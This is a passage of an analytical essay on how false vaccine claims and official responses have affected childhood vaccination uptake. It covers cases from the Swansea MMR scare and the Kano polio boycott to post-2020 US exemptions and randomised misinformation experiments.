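As Millward notes, MMR uptake had already been slipping for a couple of years before Wakefield's paper came out, and a pressure group led by the mother of an autistic child had existed since the mid-1990s. In Swansea, Wales, the local evening newspaper began a campaign against MMR in July 1997, seven months before Wakefield's paper. In the first three months it printed five front-page lead stories and at least 21 other pieces on the vaccine.

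*Impact of a local newspaper campaign* (Mason and Donnelly, 2000) compared uptake among children who turned two in the summer of 1998 with uptake among those who had turned two a year earlier. Uptake fell from 91.0% to 77.4% in the newspaper's area, around Swansea, and from 89.2% to 86.8% in the rest of Wales. If the Swansea area would otherwise have followed the rest of Wales, something local lowered uptake there by about 11 percentage points.

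Mason and Donnelly think the newspaper is the most likely cause, but accept that their design can't prove it. Long-standing local distrust is an unlikely explanation, because uptake in the area had been slightly above the Welsh average. But the newspaper presented its campaign as a parents' fight for facts, and it may have amplified worries already spreading among its readers. With only one area exposed to the campaign, nobody can separate the campaign's effect from that of anything else that happened in Swansea that year.

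A later survey in the same area, *The impact of the media on the decision of parents* (Walsh, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), started from the records of 1,019 children who turned two in the summer of 2001. Of these, 180 had received every routine vaccine except MMR, while only 38 had missed other vaccines. Families who struggle to reach a clinic would probably miss a wider mix of vaccines. The researchers then compared questionnaires from 66 parents who had refused only MMR with those from 242 parents who had accepted every vaccine.

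The refusers were much more likely to say that the media had influenced them. After adjustment for education and family history, the odds ratio was 3.1 for newspapers, 3.3 for television and 7.2 for the internet. But they were not clearly more likely to read the Swansea newspaper (74%, compared with 65% of the other parents). The two groups differed more in how they described their reaction than in their exposure, which was high in both. One refuser said a television discussion "confirmed what I thought in the first place." Parents who have refused a vaccine may afterwards give more credit to whatever supported that decision.

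Only 39% of the parents who had refused MMR agreed that it causes serious diseases, the claim a fact-checker would have targeted, although 68% thought that combining three vaccines was harmful. Just over half believed there was a conspiracy, compared with 15% of those who had accepted MMR.

#### Educated parents and early coverage

During the MMR scare, uptake in England fell more among more educated parents, although one might expect misinformation to do most damage among people with little education. Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2008), in *Anatomy of a Health Scare*, combined vaccination records for 95 English health areas with survey data on the people who lived there. They estimated that between 1998 and 2003 uptake fell by about ten percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education past 18 than among those who had left earlier. The more educated parents' uptake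 was about seven points higher before the scare and slightly lower at its height.

Most of the gap opened early, when there was little news coverage. The BBC's news website published 15 articles on the controversy in 1998 and 1999 combined, compared with 20 in a single quarter of 2001. When coverage surged in 2001, uptake began to drop among less educated parents too, and from then on it fell at about the same rate in both groups. Educated parents may have heard about the claim sooner, and television may then have spread it to everyone else. If so, information did affect uptake, but the amount of information was a poor guide to the size of the effect.

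The study's main results compare areas, and no area consists entirely of graduates or entirely of early school-leavers, so the figures for each group are extrapolations. But a separate survey of individual children born around 2000 confirmed that educated parents were less likely to accept MMR at the height of the scare. The official figures also leave out the single-disease vaccines that some parents bought privately. Richer families could afford these more easily, so protection against measles probably fell less among them than MMR uptake did. Private purchases do not explain why educated parents also cut back somewhat on vaccines that nobody had attacked.

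#### The government's response and the recovery

The government consistently supported MMR, as did most doctors. The government spent £3 million on a publicity campaign in 2001 and relaunched it in 2002, but uptake kept falling. Some of its decisions probably made parents more suspicious. It refused to offer separate vaccines while promoting patient choice. It had also paid family doctors bonuses for high vaccination rates since 1990, so some parents wondered whether the advice they got was impartial. Around the New Year of 2002 the prime minister, Tony Blair, would not say whether his baby son had had MMR, and people already distrusted that kind of silence because of the BSE affair.

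MMR uptake may have begun to recover during 2003, when newspaper stories about the vaccine became less frequent. Most accounts date the recovery from 2004, when the journalist Brian Deer exposed Wakefield's undeclared legal funding and ten of the paper's co-authors withdrew its interpretation. Official figures measure uptake by children's second birthday, about a year after MMR is due. Uptake was lowest among children due the vaccine between about May 2002 and April 2003. It was already a little higher among the next year's children, most of whom were due the vaccine before Deer's first report in February 2004. However, some of their parents may have held off and then vaccinated late because of the exposure.

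Vaccination rates recovered among toddlers, but many older children remained unprotected. Walsh and colleagues report that about 6,800 of the city's children and teenagers had not had both doses when measles broke out around Swansea in 2012. The outbreak produced more than 1,000 notified cases.

### The polio boycott in northern Nigeria

Polio vaccination stopped in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, because the state government suspended it. In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, claimed to have evidence that the oral polio vaccine contained anti-fertility substances. There were also rumours that it contained HIV. Five northern states suspended their campaigns. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) reports that four resumed within a few months, but Kano took about a year.

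Nigerian states run their own primary care, so Kano's governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, was able to halt a campaign that the federal government had ordered. He had just won office with the Sharia council's support and had reasons to make trouble for a president from a rival party. Parents in Kano could then no longer get the drops from the campaign, whatever they thought of the rumour. The episode therefore has no uptake figure comparable with the British ones, and even a perfect figure would be poor evidence of what parents believed.

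Distrust had been building for years before Nigeria's boycott of polio vaccination. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) describes a Pfizer trial that tested a new antibiotic in Kano during a meningitis epidemic in 1996. Eleven of the 200 children died, five on the new drug and six on the standard one, and families later sued Pfizer for testing the drug without informed consent. In the 1980s the federal government had set a limit of four children per woman, and some people suspected that vaccination was also meant to limit births. It also seemed odd that vaccinators came to the door with free polio drops in places where local clinics lacked basic medicines.

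The federal government had the vaccine tested, but the Sharia council rejected the results because it had no seat on the committee. A pharmacologist on one of the testing teams then announced he had found traces of oestrogen. United Nations officials replied that any traces were harmless. The deadlock ended when Kano's representatives watched tests in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country, and the state agreed to use vaccine from there. Shekarau publicly vaccinated his own daughter. Vaccination resumed although Ahmed and the pharmacologist remained unconvinced and had not retracted their claims.

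Polio cases in Nigeria rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006, and the virus spread to about 20 countries that had been free of it. The rumour outlasted the boycott. Poor funding, weak supervision and broken refrigeration had held the polio programme back before the boycott, but *From Intense Rejection to Advocacy* reports that worries about religion, safety and fertility then became the main barriers in most of the north.

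The rumour explains much less about the low uptake of other vaccines. Only 4% of children in northern Nigeria had received all their routine vaccinations in 2003, and health services there had been weak for decades. In 2024 the share was still only 22.5% in Bauchi, one of the states that had joined the boycott, but this was slightly above the national figure of 19.8%, according to *Religious leaders’ perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria*.

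### HPV vaccine in Japan, Denmark and Ireland

Health services give the HPV vaccine at around age 12, when fainting, chronic pain and unexplained fatigue become more common among girls. In all three countries, parents and journalists blamed the vaccine for such symptoms. The countries differed mainly in how officials responded.

In March 2013, Japanese newspapers and television began reporting on girls who had seizures, pain and difficulty walking after HPV vaccination. On 14 June, the health ministry stopped proactively recommending the vaccine, although eligible girls could still get it free. Uptake among girls who reached the eligible age afterwards was below 1%. The first reports and the ministry's decision came only about three months apart, so yearly figures cannot separate their effects.

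In January 2014 the ministry's own experts found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the symptoms, but the ministry left the suspension in place for another eight years, and uptake stayed close to zero for most of that time. Because of the suspension, local authorities stopped sending families the usual notices, so some girls probably never learned that they could have the vaccine. Uptake began to rise after the ministry asked local authorities in late 2020 to send out information again. It rose further when the ministry restored the full recommendation in April 2022, but in the first year after that it was still well below its old level.

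Danish officials never stopped recommending the HPV vaccine. Critical stories had appeared since 2013, and some doctors described vaccinated girls whose hearts raced when they stood up. In March 2015 the channel TV 2 broadcast a documentary about girls who believed the vaccine had made them ill, and uptake fell by about half. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the evidence that November and found no support for a link, yet uptake remained low throughout 2016. It recovered after the health authority, the national cancer society and the doctors' association launched a joint campaign in 2017, in which they answered parents' questions on Facebook and told the stories of women with cervical cancer.

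In Ireland a parents' group called REGRET formed in 2015. It lobbied politicians, spread its members' stories on social media and appeared in a television documentary that December. Uptake of the HPV vaccine fell by 36 percentage points in two school years, although the health service recommended it throughout. In 2017 the health service campaigned for the vaccine with charities and medical bodies. Laura Brennan, a woman in her twenties who was dying of cervical cancer, became the campaign's best-known voice. Uptake rose to about 62% in the next school year and about 70% the year after.

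The Danish and Irish campaigns both began when uptake was near its lowest point, so some of the recovery might have happened without them as news coverage faded.

### Why the same claim did little harm elsewhere

The fear that whooping cough vaccine damaged the brain also reached the United States. The television programme *DPT: Vaccine Roulette* publicised it in 1982, angry parents founded a national organisation, and lawsuits drove two of the three American manufacturers out of the market. Yet vaccination did not collapse as it had in Britain, as Prabhu points out. Unlike British children, American children had to show proof of vaccination before they could start school, so even parents who believed the programme had a reason to vaccinate.

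*Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (1998) compared four countries that kept vaccination coverage high (the United States, Hungary, Poland and East Germany) with eight where campaigns against the vaccine had disrupted vaccination, among them Britain, Sweden and Japan. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times rarer in the first group. This is strong evidence of the harm done when coverage falls, but weak evidence about why it falls, because the study grouped countries by whether vaccination had suffered. Three of the four countries with high coverage were also communist states for most of the period, with compulsory vaccination and a controlled press.

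Kenya offers a closer comparison with Nigeria. In August 2015 its Catholic bishops told their followers to boycott a polio campaign because they doubted the vaccine's safety. They had complained the year before that a tetanus vaccine contained a contraceptive. Catholics make up about 23% of Kenyans. After the campaign, surveyors looked for the ink mark that vaccinators leave on a child's finger, and found it on 93% of children, compared with 94% after a campaign in November 2014. These results come from Njeru, Ajack and colleagues (2016), in *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage?*

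The bishops did have some effect. Refusals by parents rose from 6% of missed children in 2014 to 12% in 2015, or from about 0.4% to 0.8% of all children. Far more children missed the drops because nobody had visited the house (44% of those missed) or because they were out when the vaccinators called (38%).

Njeru and colleagues attribute the contrast with Nigeria to northern Nigerians' memory of the Pfizer trial and their low use of modern health services. A simpler difference is that Kano's governor endorsed the rumour and could stop the vaccinators from coming, while Kenya's bishops could only ask parents to refuse. Kenya's government postponed the campaign for talks, then held it despite the bishops' opposition.

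### What the falls have in common

Vaccination came closest to stopping where the authorities withdrew their support, as in Kano and with HPV vaccine in Japan. Japan's government had also suspended whooping cough vaccination in 1975 after two infants died, and coverage of infants then fell below 10%. Where governments continued to support vaccination, the falls were smaller. MMR coverage fell by 12 percentage points in England, and HPV coverage fell by 36 points in Ireland and about 50 in Denmark. In Britain in the 1970s, when ministers were hesitant and doctors were divided, whooping cough vaccination fell by 40 to 50 points.

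This pattern supports the explanation that emphasizes the role of officials, with two reservations. Officials may withdraw support for a vaccine where the public is already most alarmed, in which case the scare partly caused their decision. And Denmark's fall was as large as Britain's in the 1970s although Danish officials kept recommending the vaccine, so a scare can cause a large fall in vaccination even when officials don't withdraw support.

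Each of the six episodes involved a claim that was false or later proved false, but vaccination programmes have also suffered for other reasons. Japan withdrew its MMR vaccine in 1993 because the mumps component carried a small but real risk of meningitis. Ghinai and colleagues note that whooping cough returned in Sweden after an expert publicly questioned whether children needed the vaccine. A person can doubt the need for a vaccine without saying anything false about its safety. Kenya and the United States also show that a frightening false claim is not enough to cause a large fall. Its effect depended on whether officials acted on it and whether parents could easily refuse.

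It is still hard to believe that these falls would have happened without the claims. Parents in Britain refused MMR, the one vaccine under attack, and accepted most of the others. Inconvenient clinics or a general distrust of doctors would have reduced uptake of the other vaccines too. Distrust probably helped people to believe the claims, but its role is easy to overrate in hindsight, because almost any country has had a recent scandal that seems to explain a scare. Denmark had no equivalent of BSE or the Pfizer trial, and Danes trust their public institutions more than most Europeans do.

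These cases give less support to the idea that the amount of misinformation matters. Two of the scares gained credibility from papers by doctors at well-known London hospitals, which described 35 and 12 children. In Kano the claim came from a physician who led a religious council. Social media contributed in Ireland, but television and politicians also gave the parents' group a hearing. A small number of messages from people with standing caused most of the fall in vaccination, so these cases provide little evidence about the effect of a large number of messages from people without such standing.

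### Famous scares are a selected sample

Researchers study these episodes because uptake fell after a well-known claim. Suppose a hundred alarming stories about vaccines appear and uptake falls after five of them. Anyone who studies only those five will find a claim before every fall and may conclude that such claims are very dangerous, although the other 95 had no effect. Kenya's boycott is one of the few measured cases in which a claim failed to reduce uptake. The HPV vaccine in England may be another, since the same stories about ill girls reached English parents and more than 80% of girls still got the vaccine.

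The sample also leaves out low uptake that wasn't caused by a scare. Britain introduced a measles vaccine in 1968, but uptake remained low by international standards for the next twenty years, according to Millward. There were still 86,000 measles cases in 1988, far more than in the Swansea outbreak. Historians don't write about this as a crisis, because uptake hadn't fallen from a high level and there was nobody like Wakefield to blame. Uptake improved when the combined MMR vaccine arrived and the health service began to pay doctors for results and use computers to follow up children who had missed their vaccinations.

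Comparisons within an episode avoid part of this problem. Whooping cough vaccination fell while diphtheria and tetanus vaccination held up, and that contrast is informative however famous the scare was. So is the difference between Swansea and the rest of Wales. But Swansea was not chosen at random. Mason worked for the local health authority, and he and Donnelly may have examined the newspaper because they had already noticed the fall.

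The six episodes are therefore good evidence that a false claim can cause a large, sudden fall in uptake of a particular vaccine. They can't show how often false claims do this, or what share of all missed vaccinations they cause. They are an especially poor guide to slow declines across many vaccines at once, like those since 2020, because none of the six was a decline of that kind.

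## Why childhood vaccination has fallen since 2020

Since 2020, coverage has fallen for most routine childhood vaccines at once, and no single rumour set off the decline. WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, track the trend mainly through DTP, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which babies should get three times in their first year. The agencies estimated at the time that the share of infants who got all three doses fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, when the pandemic closed clinics and kept families at home.

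Countries have since made up most of that loss. According to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026), 85% of infants completed the three doses in 2025, one point below the 2019 level, and 90% had at least one. Global coverage has stayed within a narrow range since 2009, while social media spread to most of the world. False claims have not caused a worldwide collapse in coverage, though they may have done harm that better services offset.

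Vaccination coverage is now higher than in 2019 in the Americas and South-East Asia, but still lower in Africa, Europe and the Eastern Mediterranean. The Western Pacific is furthest below its 2019 level, and its coverage fell further in 2025. Of the 95 countries that had less than 90% coverage in 2019, 30 have improved and 65 have stagnated or declined.

### Unreached children and refusing parents

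In 2025, about 13.5 million children received no vaccines in their first year. More than half of them live in countries that UNICEF classes as fragile, conflict-affected or vulnerable, which have about a third of the world's children. A child there is therefore at least twice as likely as a child elsewhere to receive none. In Sudan, the share of infants who received a first DTP dose rose by 35 percentage points in a single year, during a civil war. Parents' opinions rarely change that fast, so the most likely reason is that vaccinators reached families they had missed before. In Syria, that share fell by six points.

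Another 7.3 million infants started DTP but dropped out before their first measles dose. Together the two groups make up nearly 21 million children without measles vaccine, and about two-thirds of them had received no other vaccine either. In the British MMR scare, by contrast, most parents who refused MMR accepted the other vaccines. This suggests that fear of the measles vaccine specifically explains only a small part of the global gap, although some parents refuse all vaccines.

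There is no worldwide count of vaccine refusals. WHO and UNICEF estimate how many children received each dose, but not why others missed it. UNICEF attributes slipping coverage in middle- and high-income countries to "shifting political commitment, structural challenges or rising hesitancy", without estimating how much each contributed. South Africa's first-dose DTP coverage has dropped by 20 percentage points since 2019. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, coverage with the first measles dose fell by 23 points in 2025, a year after the largest rise in its region. Such a swing could as easily reflect interrupted supplies or poor records as a change in parents' attitudes.

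Funding cuts probably explain little of the fall so far. The vaccine alliance Gavi reports that the 57 lower-income countries it supports vaccinated a record 73 million children in 2025 (*Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation*, 2026). But UNICEF warns that the latest estimates don't yet show the full effect of recent cuts in international health aid. Countries submitted only 18 national vaccination surveys for those estimates, down from 50 in 2024. If coverage drops over the next few years, the cuts will have coincided with the spread of cheap AI-written text, and researchers will have less data for separating their effects.

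### How much of the US fall exemptions explain

American children rarely miss vaccines because of war or a lack of clinics, so refusal could explain more of the fall in the United States. Most states grant nonmedical exemptions, which let a child attend school without a required vaccine on religious or personal grounds.

The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects the states' figures for kindergartners, who are mostly five years old. The last column of this table shows all children without a record of two MMR doses, minus those who are exempt.

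| School year | Two doses of MMR | Exempt from at least one vaccine | No MMR record and no exemption (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 95.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 2020–21 | 93.9% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 2024–25 | 92.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 2025–26 | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

The last column gives minimums because some exempt children have had MMR. Their exemption may be only for a different vaccine, or their parents may have found it easier to sign a form than to look for a lost record.

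Over the whole period, MMR coverage fell by 2.8 percentage points and exemptions rose by 1.7. The rise in exemptions can therefore account for at most about 60% of the fall, even if every additional exemption meant another child without MMR. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families (2026) attributes the whole increase in exemptions since 2019–20 to nonmedical exemptions.

The causes seem to have changed since 2020. In the first pandemic year, coverage fell by 1.3 percentage points, but exemptions also fell slightly, so they can't explain the drop. Families had missed check-ups, and schools that taught online had less reason to follow up on missing vaccination records. Over the next four years, coverage fell by another 1.4 points and exemptions rose by the same amount, which is enough to account for all of that decline.

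In the latest year, exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points, but MMR coverage fell by only 0.1. If each new exemption had meant one fewer MMR vaccination, and nothing else had changed, coverage would have fallen by 0.6 points. Perhaps many of the new exemptions went to children who would have lacked a vaccination record anyway, because parents who used to ignore the school's letters now sign an exemption form.

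Missing records also inflate estimates of how many children are at risk. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) counts about 280,000 kindergartners without proof of two MMR doses and 155,000 with an exemption, so at least 125,000 had neither proof nor an exemption. James Campbell of the American Academy of Pediatrics concludes that more than a quarter of a million are susceptible to measles, according to ABC30 Fresno's *Kindergarten vaccination rates inch down yet again; exemptions reach record high* (2026). But some of the 280,000 have had both doses and lost the paperwork, and others have had one dose, which protects about 93% of children.

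Exemption figures are better evidence of parents' decisions than missing records are, but they don't distinguish between parents' reasons. A mother may believe that MMR causes autism, or she may accept that it is safe but object to the government requiring it. Some parents came to resent vaccine mandates during the pandemic.

Disruption from the pandemic could still be lowering coverage. Most children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 were born in late 2019 or 2020, so their first MMR dose was due when many families were avoiding clinics. They had several years to catch up, but some will not have. The first children born in 2022 or later will start kindergarten in autumn 2027. If coverage is still this low among them, missed appointments during the pandemic will no longer explain it.

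### Federal vaccine policy

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. That June he replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026).

On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that there was no link. The new version described "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim without an evidence base, because studies had not ruled out a link (Goodman, 2025, *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines*, CNN). No study can rule out an effect of every conceivable size, so the same objection would apply to any food that babies eat. Large studies have repeatedly looked for a link and found none.

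HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) announced that the CDC's acting director had signed a revised childhood schedule on 5 January 2026. The revision cut the number of diseases covered by the recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, but a federal judge blocked it in March, according to Scientific American's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026). The health department appealed. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a judge in California let a separate challenge by several states proceed.

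On 10 August President Trump signed an executive order that asked Kennedy for plans to split MMR into three separate vaccines. It also called for doctors to give all childhood vaccines at separate visits where feasible. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) gives as the reason that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country. The order can't legally change the schedule, because only the CDC's director can do that, after an open meeting of the advisory committee (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026).

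The order's effect therefore depends on how parents and doctors respond. A parent may take it as a sign that MMR is unsafe. If doctors followed it, families would have to make many more appointments, which would be a practical barrier even for parents who have no doubts. David Mandell, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that this would make vaccination "much more challenging" for families. Britain's chief medical officer refused separate vaccines around 2000 for much the same reason.

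#### Whether these changes caused the fall

Campbell told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC30 Fresno, that the "root cause" is primarily a year or so of chaos and confusion over federal recommendations. That can't explain most of the fall in coverage, because 2.7 of the 2.8 points lost since 2019–20 had gone by the school year that began in autumn 2024, before Kennedy took office. Exemptions had also been rising, from 3.3% to 3.6% in 2024–25, according to CBS News, and they reached a record high for the fourth year in a row in 2025–26.

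The changes that drew the most attention came too late to affect these figures much. Children in the 2025–26 data were already in school when the CDC rewrote its autism page, and the executive order came one week before the agency published the figures. Kennedy's campaigning before 2025 may have discouraged some parents from vaccinating their children, but he held no office then, so any such effect would support the misinformation explanation and not the one about officials.

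Campbell's claim fits the recent jump in exemptions better. Exemptions rose twice as much in 2025–26 as in the year before, and they rose in 41 states, up from 36. Parents who enrolled a child in the summer of 2025 had seen Kennedy take charge and dismiss the advisory committee. They had also seen a large measles outbreak in Texas, which one might expect to make some of them more willing to vaccinate. Nobody has separated these influences from changes in state rules, and the jump has so far reduced MMR coverage only slightly.

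Kindergarten vaccination figures will take years to reflect some recent policy efforts. Hepatitis B vaccination begins at birth, so any effect of officials' recent attempts to change the advice for newborns will appear in these figures around 2031, when those children start school. Records of vaccinations in infancy could show an effect sooner.

### An experiment with the CDC's new wording

Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues tested whether the CDC's rewritten autism page could change people's minds. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the old statement that there is no link between vaccines and autism, another read the new version, and a control group read neither. All three groups then rated statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale, according to *Words matter* from CIDRAP, an infectious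 disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that people who read the new version judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more open to conspiracy theories and selective uses of research. The effect varied little by political affiliation.

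CIDRAP writes that this group was "less likely to get recommended vaccinations", but the experiment measured intentions, right after a single reading. Those intentions concerned the participants' own vaccinations, while the text was about vaccines for infants. Parents may be more cautious about a baby than about themselves, or may follow the paediatrician whatever they think of a web page. In a passage on uptake that Nautilus quotes, Böhm's team writes more cautiously that even modest declines "could translate into preventable illness" if they last and affect the whole population.

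The experiment supports the idea that official statements matter, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the CDC's name. Both texts came from the CDC, so the new one might have had the same effect on an antivaccine website. A fourth group that read the new text under another name would have helped separate the effect of the CDC's name from that of the misleading content.

KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism by April 2025, seven months before the CDC changed its website. Fewer than 5% thought the claim was definitely true, and most people were unsure. Widespread exposure had therefore produced few firm believers, at a time when more than nine in ten kindergartners had both MMR doses. Because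 so many people were unsure, a statement from the CDC might lead some to refuse vaccination, though a trusted doctor might change their minds.

### Partisanship and lost trust

The pandemic made vaccination more partisan in the United States, and some hostility to COVID-19 vaccines may have spread to older ones. Nautilus describes a survey of more than 2,900 adults by Johns Hopkins University researchers, funded by Merck, which makes an MMR vaccine. People who got their news from far-right outlets such as Breitbart and Newsmax were more than twice as likely to be hesitant about MMR, while those who relied on physicians were the least hesitant. But people choose their news, so the outlets may have attracted people who were already hesitant as well as making others hesitant.

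Party loyalty does not reliably predict vaccination coverage in individual states. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) lists West Virginia as having the highest MMR coverage, at 98.9%, and Idaho the lowest, at 75.2%. Both states vote heavily Republican, and their residents see much the same national news. West Virginia has long made exemptions very hard to get, while 17.5% of Idaho's kindergartners had one in 2025–26. Even in Idaho, at least 7% of kindergartners had neither an exemption nor an MMR record.

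Exemptions also rose in both Republican and Democratic states. They increased in 41 states, and Donald Trump won 31 states in 2024, so he lost at least ten of the states where exemptions rose. Exemptions may still have risen more in Republican areas, since national totals can obscure such a difference.

Evidence on trust is harder to interpret. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,006 adults a few days after the CDC changed its website and found that Americans were more likely to accept guidance on vaccine safety from the American Medical Association than from the CDC. Falling trust in the CDC might limit the harm from its new advice if parents turn to their doctors instead, but other parents may stop trusting both.

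Trusting people usually vaccinate more, but raising trust may not raise vaccination. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment with about 1,700 people that produced average trust in science of 5.0 in one group and 4.3 in the other. The more trusting group had lower intentions to get vaccinated, at 4.9 compared with 5.3, which the researchers had not expected. Although briefly changing people's opinion of science is a weak substitute for years of experience with a doctor or a government, the result is evidence against assuming that distrust causes refusal whenever a survey links the two.

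### The loss of measles elimination status

Canada reached a full year of continuous measles spread before the United States did, so it lost its elimination status first. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, announced the loss on 10 November 2025. The Americas lost their status too, because a region keeps it only if every country in the region does.

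PAHO's commission reviewed the other countries from 10 to 13 November 2026 and concluded that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had also lost measles elimination status, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). PAHO's director accepted this conclusion and announced the decision on 17 November. By then the United States had recorded more than 5,400 cases and 10 deaths that year, according to Contagion Live. The virus has spread mostly among unvaccinated people, at the highest rate in more than 30 years, according to PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026).

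US kindergarten coverage barely changed in the year before the decision, so the decision does not prove that vaccination had just collapsed. The number of unvaccinated children builds up over many years, and outbreaks start where those children are clustered. Jen Kates of KFF told the Arizona Daily Star that large drops in certain areas were driving the national fall.

Canada lost its measles-elimination status a year before the United States, although its national government had consistently recommended the measles vaccine, so a country can lose the status without federal turmoil like that in Washington. *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (7 News Belize, 2026) quotes PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, as saying that Canada has since stopped the outbreak that led to the loss. The Americas as a region also lost the status, even though average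 coverage there with DTP, another basic childhood vaccine, had risen above its 2019 level.

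## How much vaccine-sceptical content changes intentions

Böhm's experiment with the CDC's web page is one of dozens in which researchers have shown people misleading text about health and then asked about their beliefs or plans. Because the researchers assign texts at random, such trials can show that a text changed people's answers, which the history of vaccine scares can't. The trials measure the effect per exposure, and a large study of Facebook links has combined such measurements with data on how many people saw each link.

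### Experiments with false posts

In September 2020, before the UK or the US had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues asked 8,001 adults in the two countries whether they would accept one (*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, 2021). In each country, about 3,000 people then saw five social media posts containing misinformation, about 1,000 saw accurate posts, and everyone answered the question again. At the start, 54% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept. Compared with the accurate posts, the misinformation lowered that share by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US.

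That is a large fall for a few minutes' reading, but it includes people who became slightly less certain and answered that they were unsure but leaning towards yes, so it doesn't mean that six people in every hundred decided to refuse. The accurate posts may have reassured the people who saw them, which would widen the gap between the groups. After every post, the researchers asked participants whether it had made them less inclined to get the vaccine, which may have nudged them towards saying that it had. Heidi Larson, one of Loomba's co-authors, said in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment".

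Later experiments with a less leading design found no such fall. De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, recruited 1,269 unvaccinated people in June 2021, when real vaccines were available. Some saw two neutral headlines and an invented antivaccine one, such as a claim that a former Pfizer employee had been in a fatal crash just before he could reveal the vaccine's dangers. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to get the vaccine was 4.99 among people who saw an antivaccine headline and 4.96 among those who saw only neutral ones. True but discouraging headlines, such as one about rare blood clots, made no clear difference either.

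A further experiment by the same team measured belief and intention separately. Some of its 1,548 participants saw a false headline once, and others saw it twice, about three days apart. Those who saw an antivaccine headline twice rated it as more accurate (2.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.18), but they were no less willing to get vaccinated. Across the whole sample, people's accuracy ratings for false headlines had almost no correlation with their intentions.

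Other factors might explain why these experiments found no effect. Anyone still unvaccinated in the summer of 2021 had heard about the vaccines for months and may have settled on a view. The participants were also young, with an average age below 30. In earlier work by two members of the team, a false headline about a contact-tracing app lowered intentions to download it by 5%, but a conspiracy story about COVID-19 vaccines did not significantly change intentions to get vaccinated.

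### What the trials show together

*The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation* (Schmid, Altay and Scherer, 2023) reviewed 64 randomised trials with 37,552 participants, on topics from vaccines to smoking and climate change. It included only trials that compared misinformation with unrelated text or with nothing. It excluded comparisons with accurate information, like Loomba's, because they don't show how much of the difference comes from the falsehood and how much from the facts.

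The trials contained 31 tests of whether misinformation changed intentions. Misinformation made intentions less healthy in seven, had no significant effect in 15, gave mixed results in six and had the opposite effect in three. In one of those three, German health workers who read antivaccine misinformation became more likely to recommend some COVID-19 vaccines to patients.

A count like this can miss a small effect, because a trial with a few hundred participants will often fail to detect a real change of one or two points. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging effect sizes. In *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, Schmid and Bauer (2025) pooled 14 studies with 18,115 participants and found that reading health misinformation raised belief in it by 0.24 standard deviations. This means the average reader believes the claim more strongly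 than about 59% of people who haven't read it.

Longer texts raised belief by 0.41 standard deviations, but short statements raised it by only 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experiments with headlines may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of an hour-long documentary or a long exchange with a chatbot. People scrolling through a feed mostly see short statements. Walsh reports in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90% of people on social media read only the headline.

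Schmid and Bauer's average of 0.24 is for effects on belief, and effects on intention are probably smaller. Van der Linden and colleagues call the effects of misinformation on belief "typically very large", which is hard to reconcile with that average, but they agree that the average effect on intentions is small. A small average effect can still matter if enough people see the content.

### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

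Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that total for the United States in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They began with two experiments involving 18,725 people. In one, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked.

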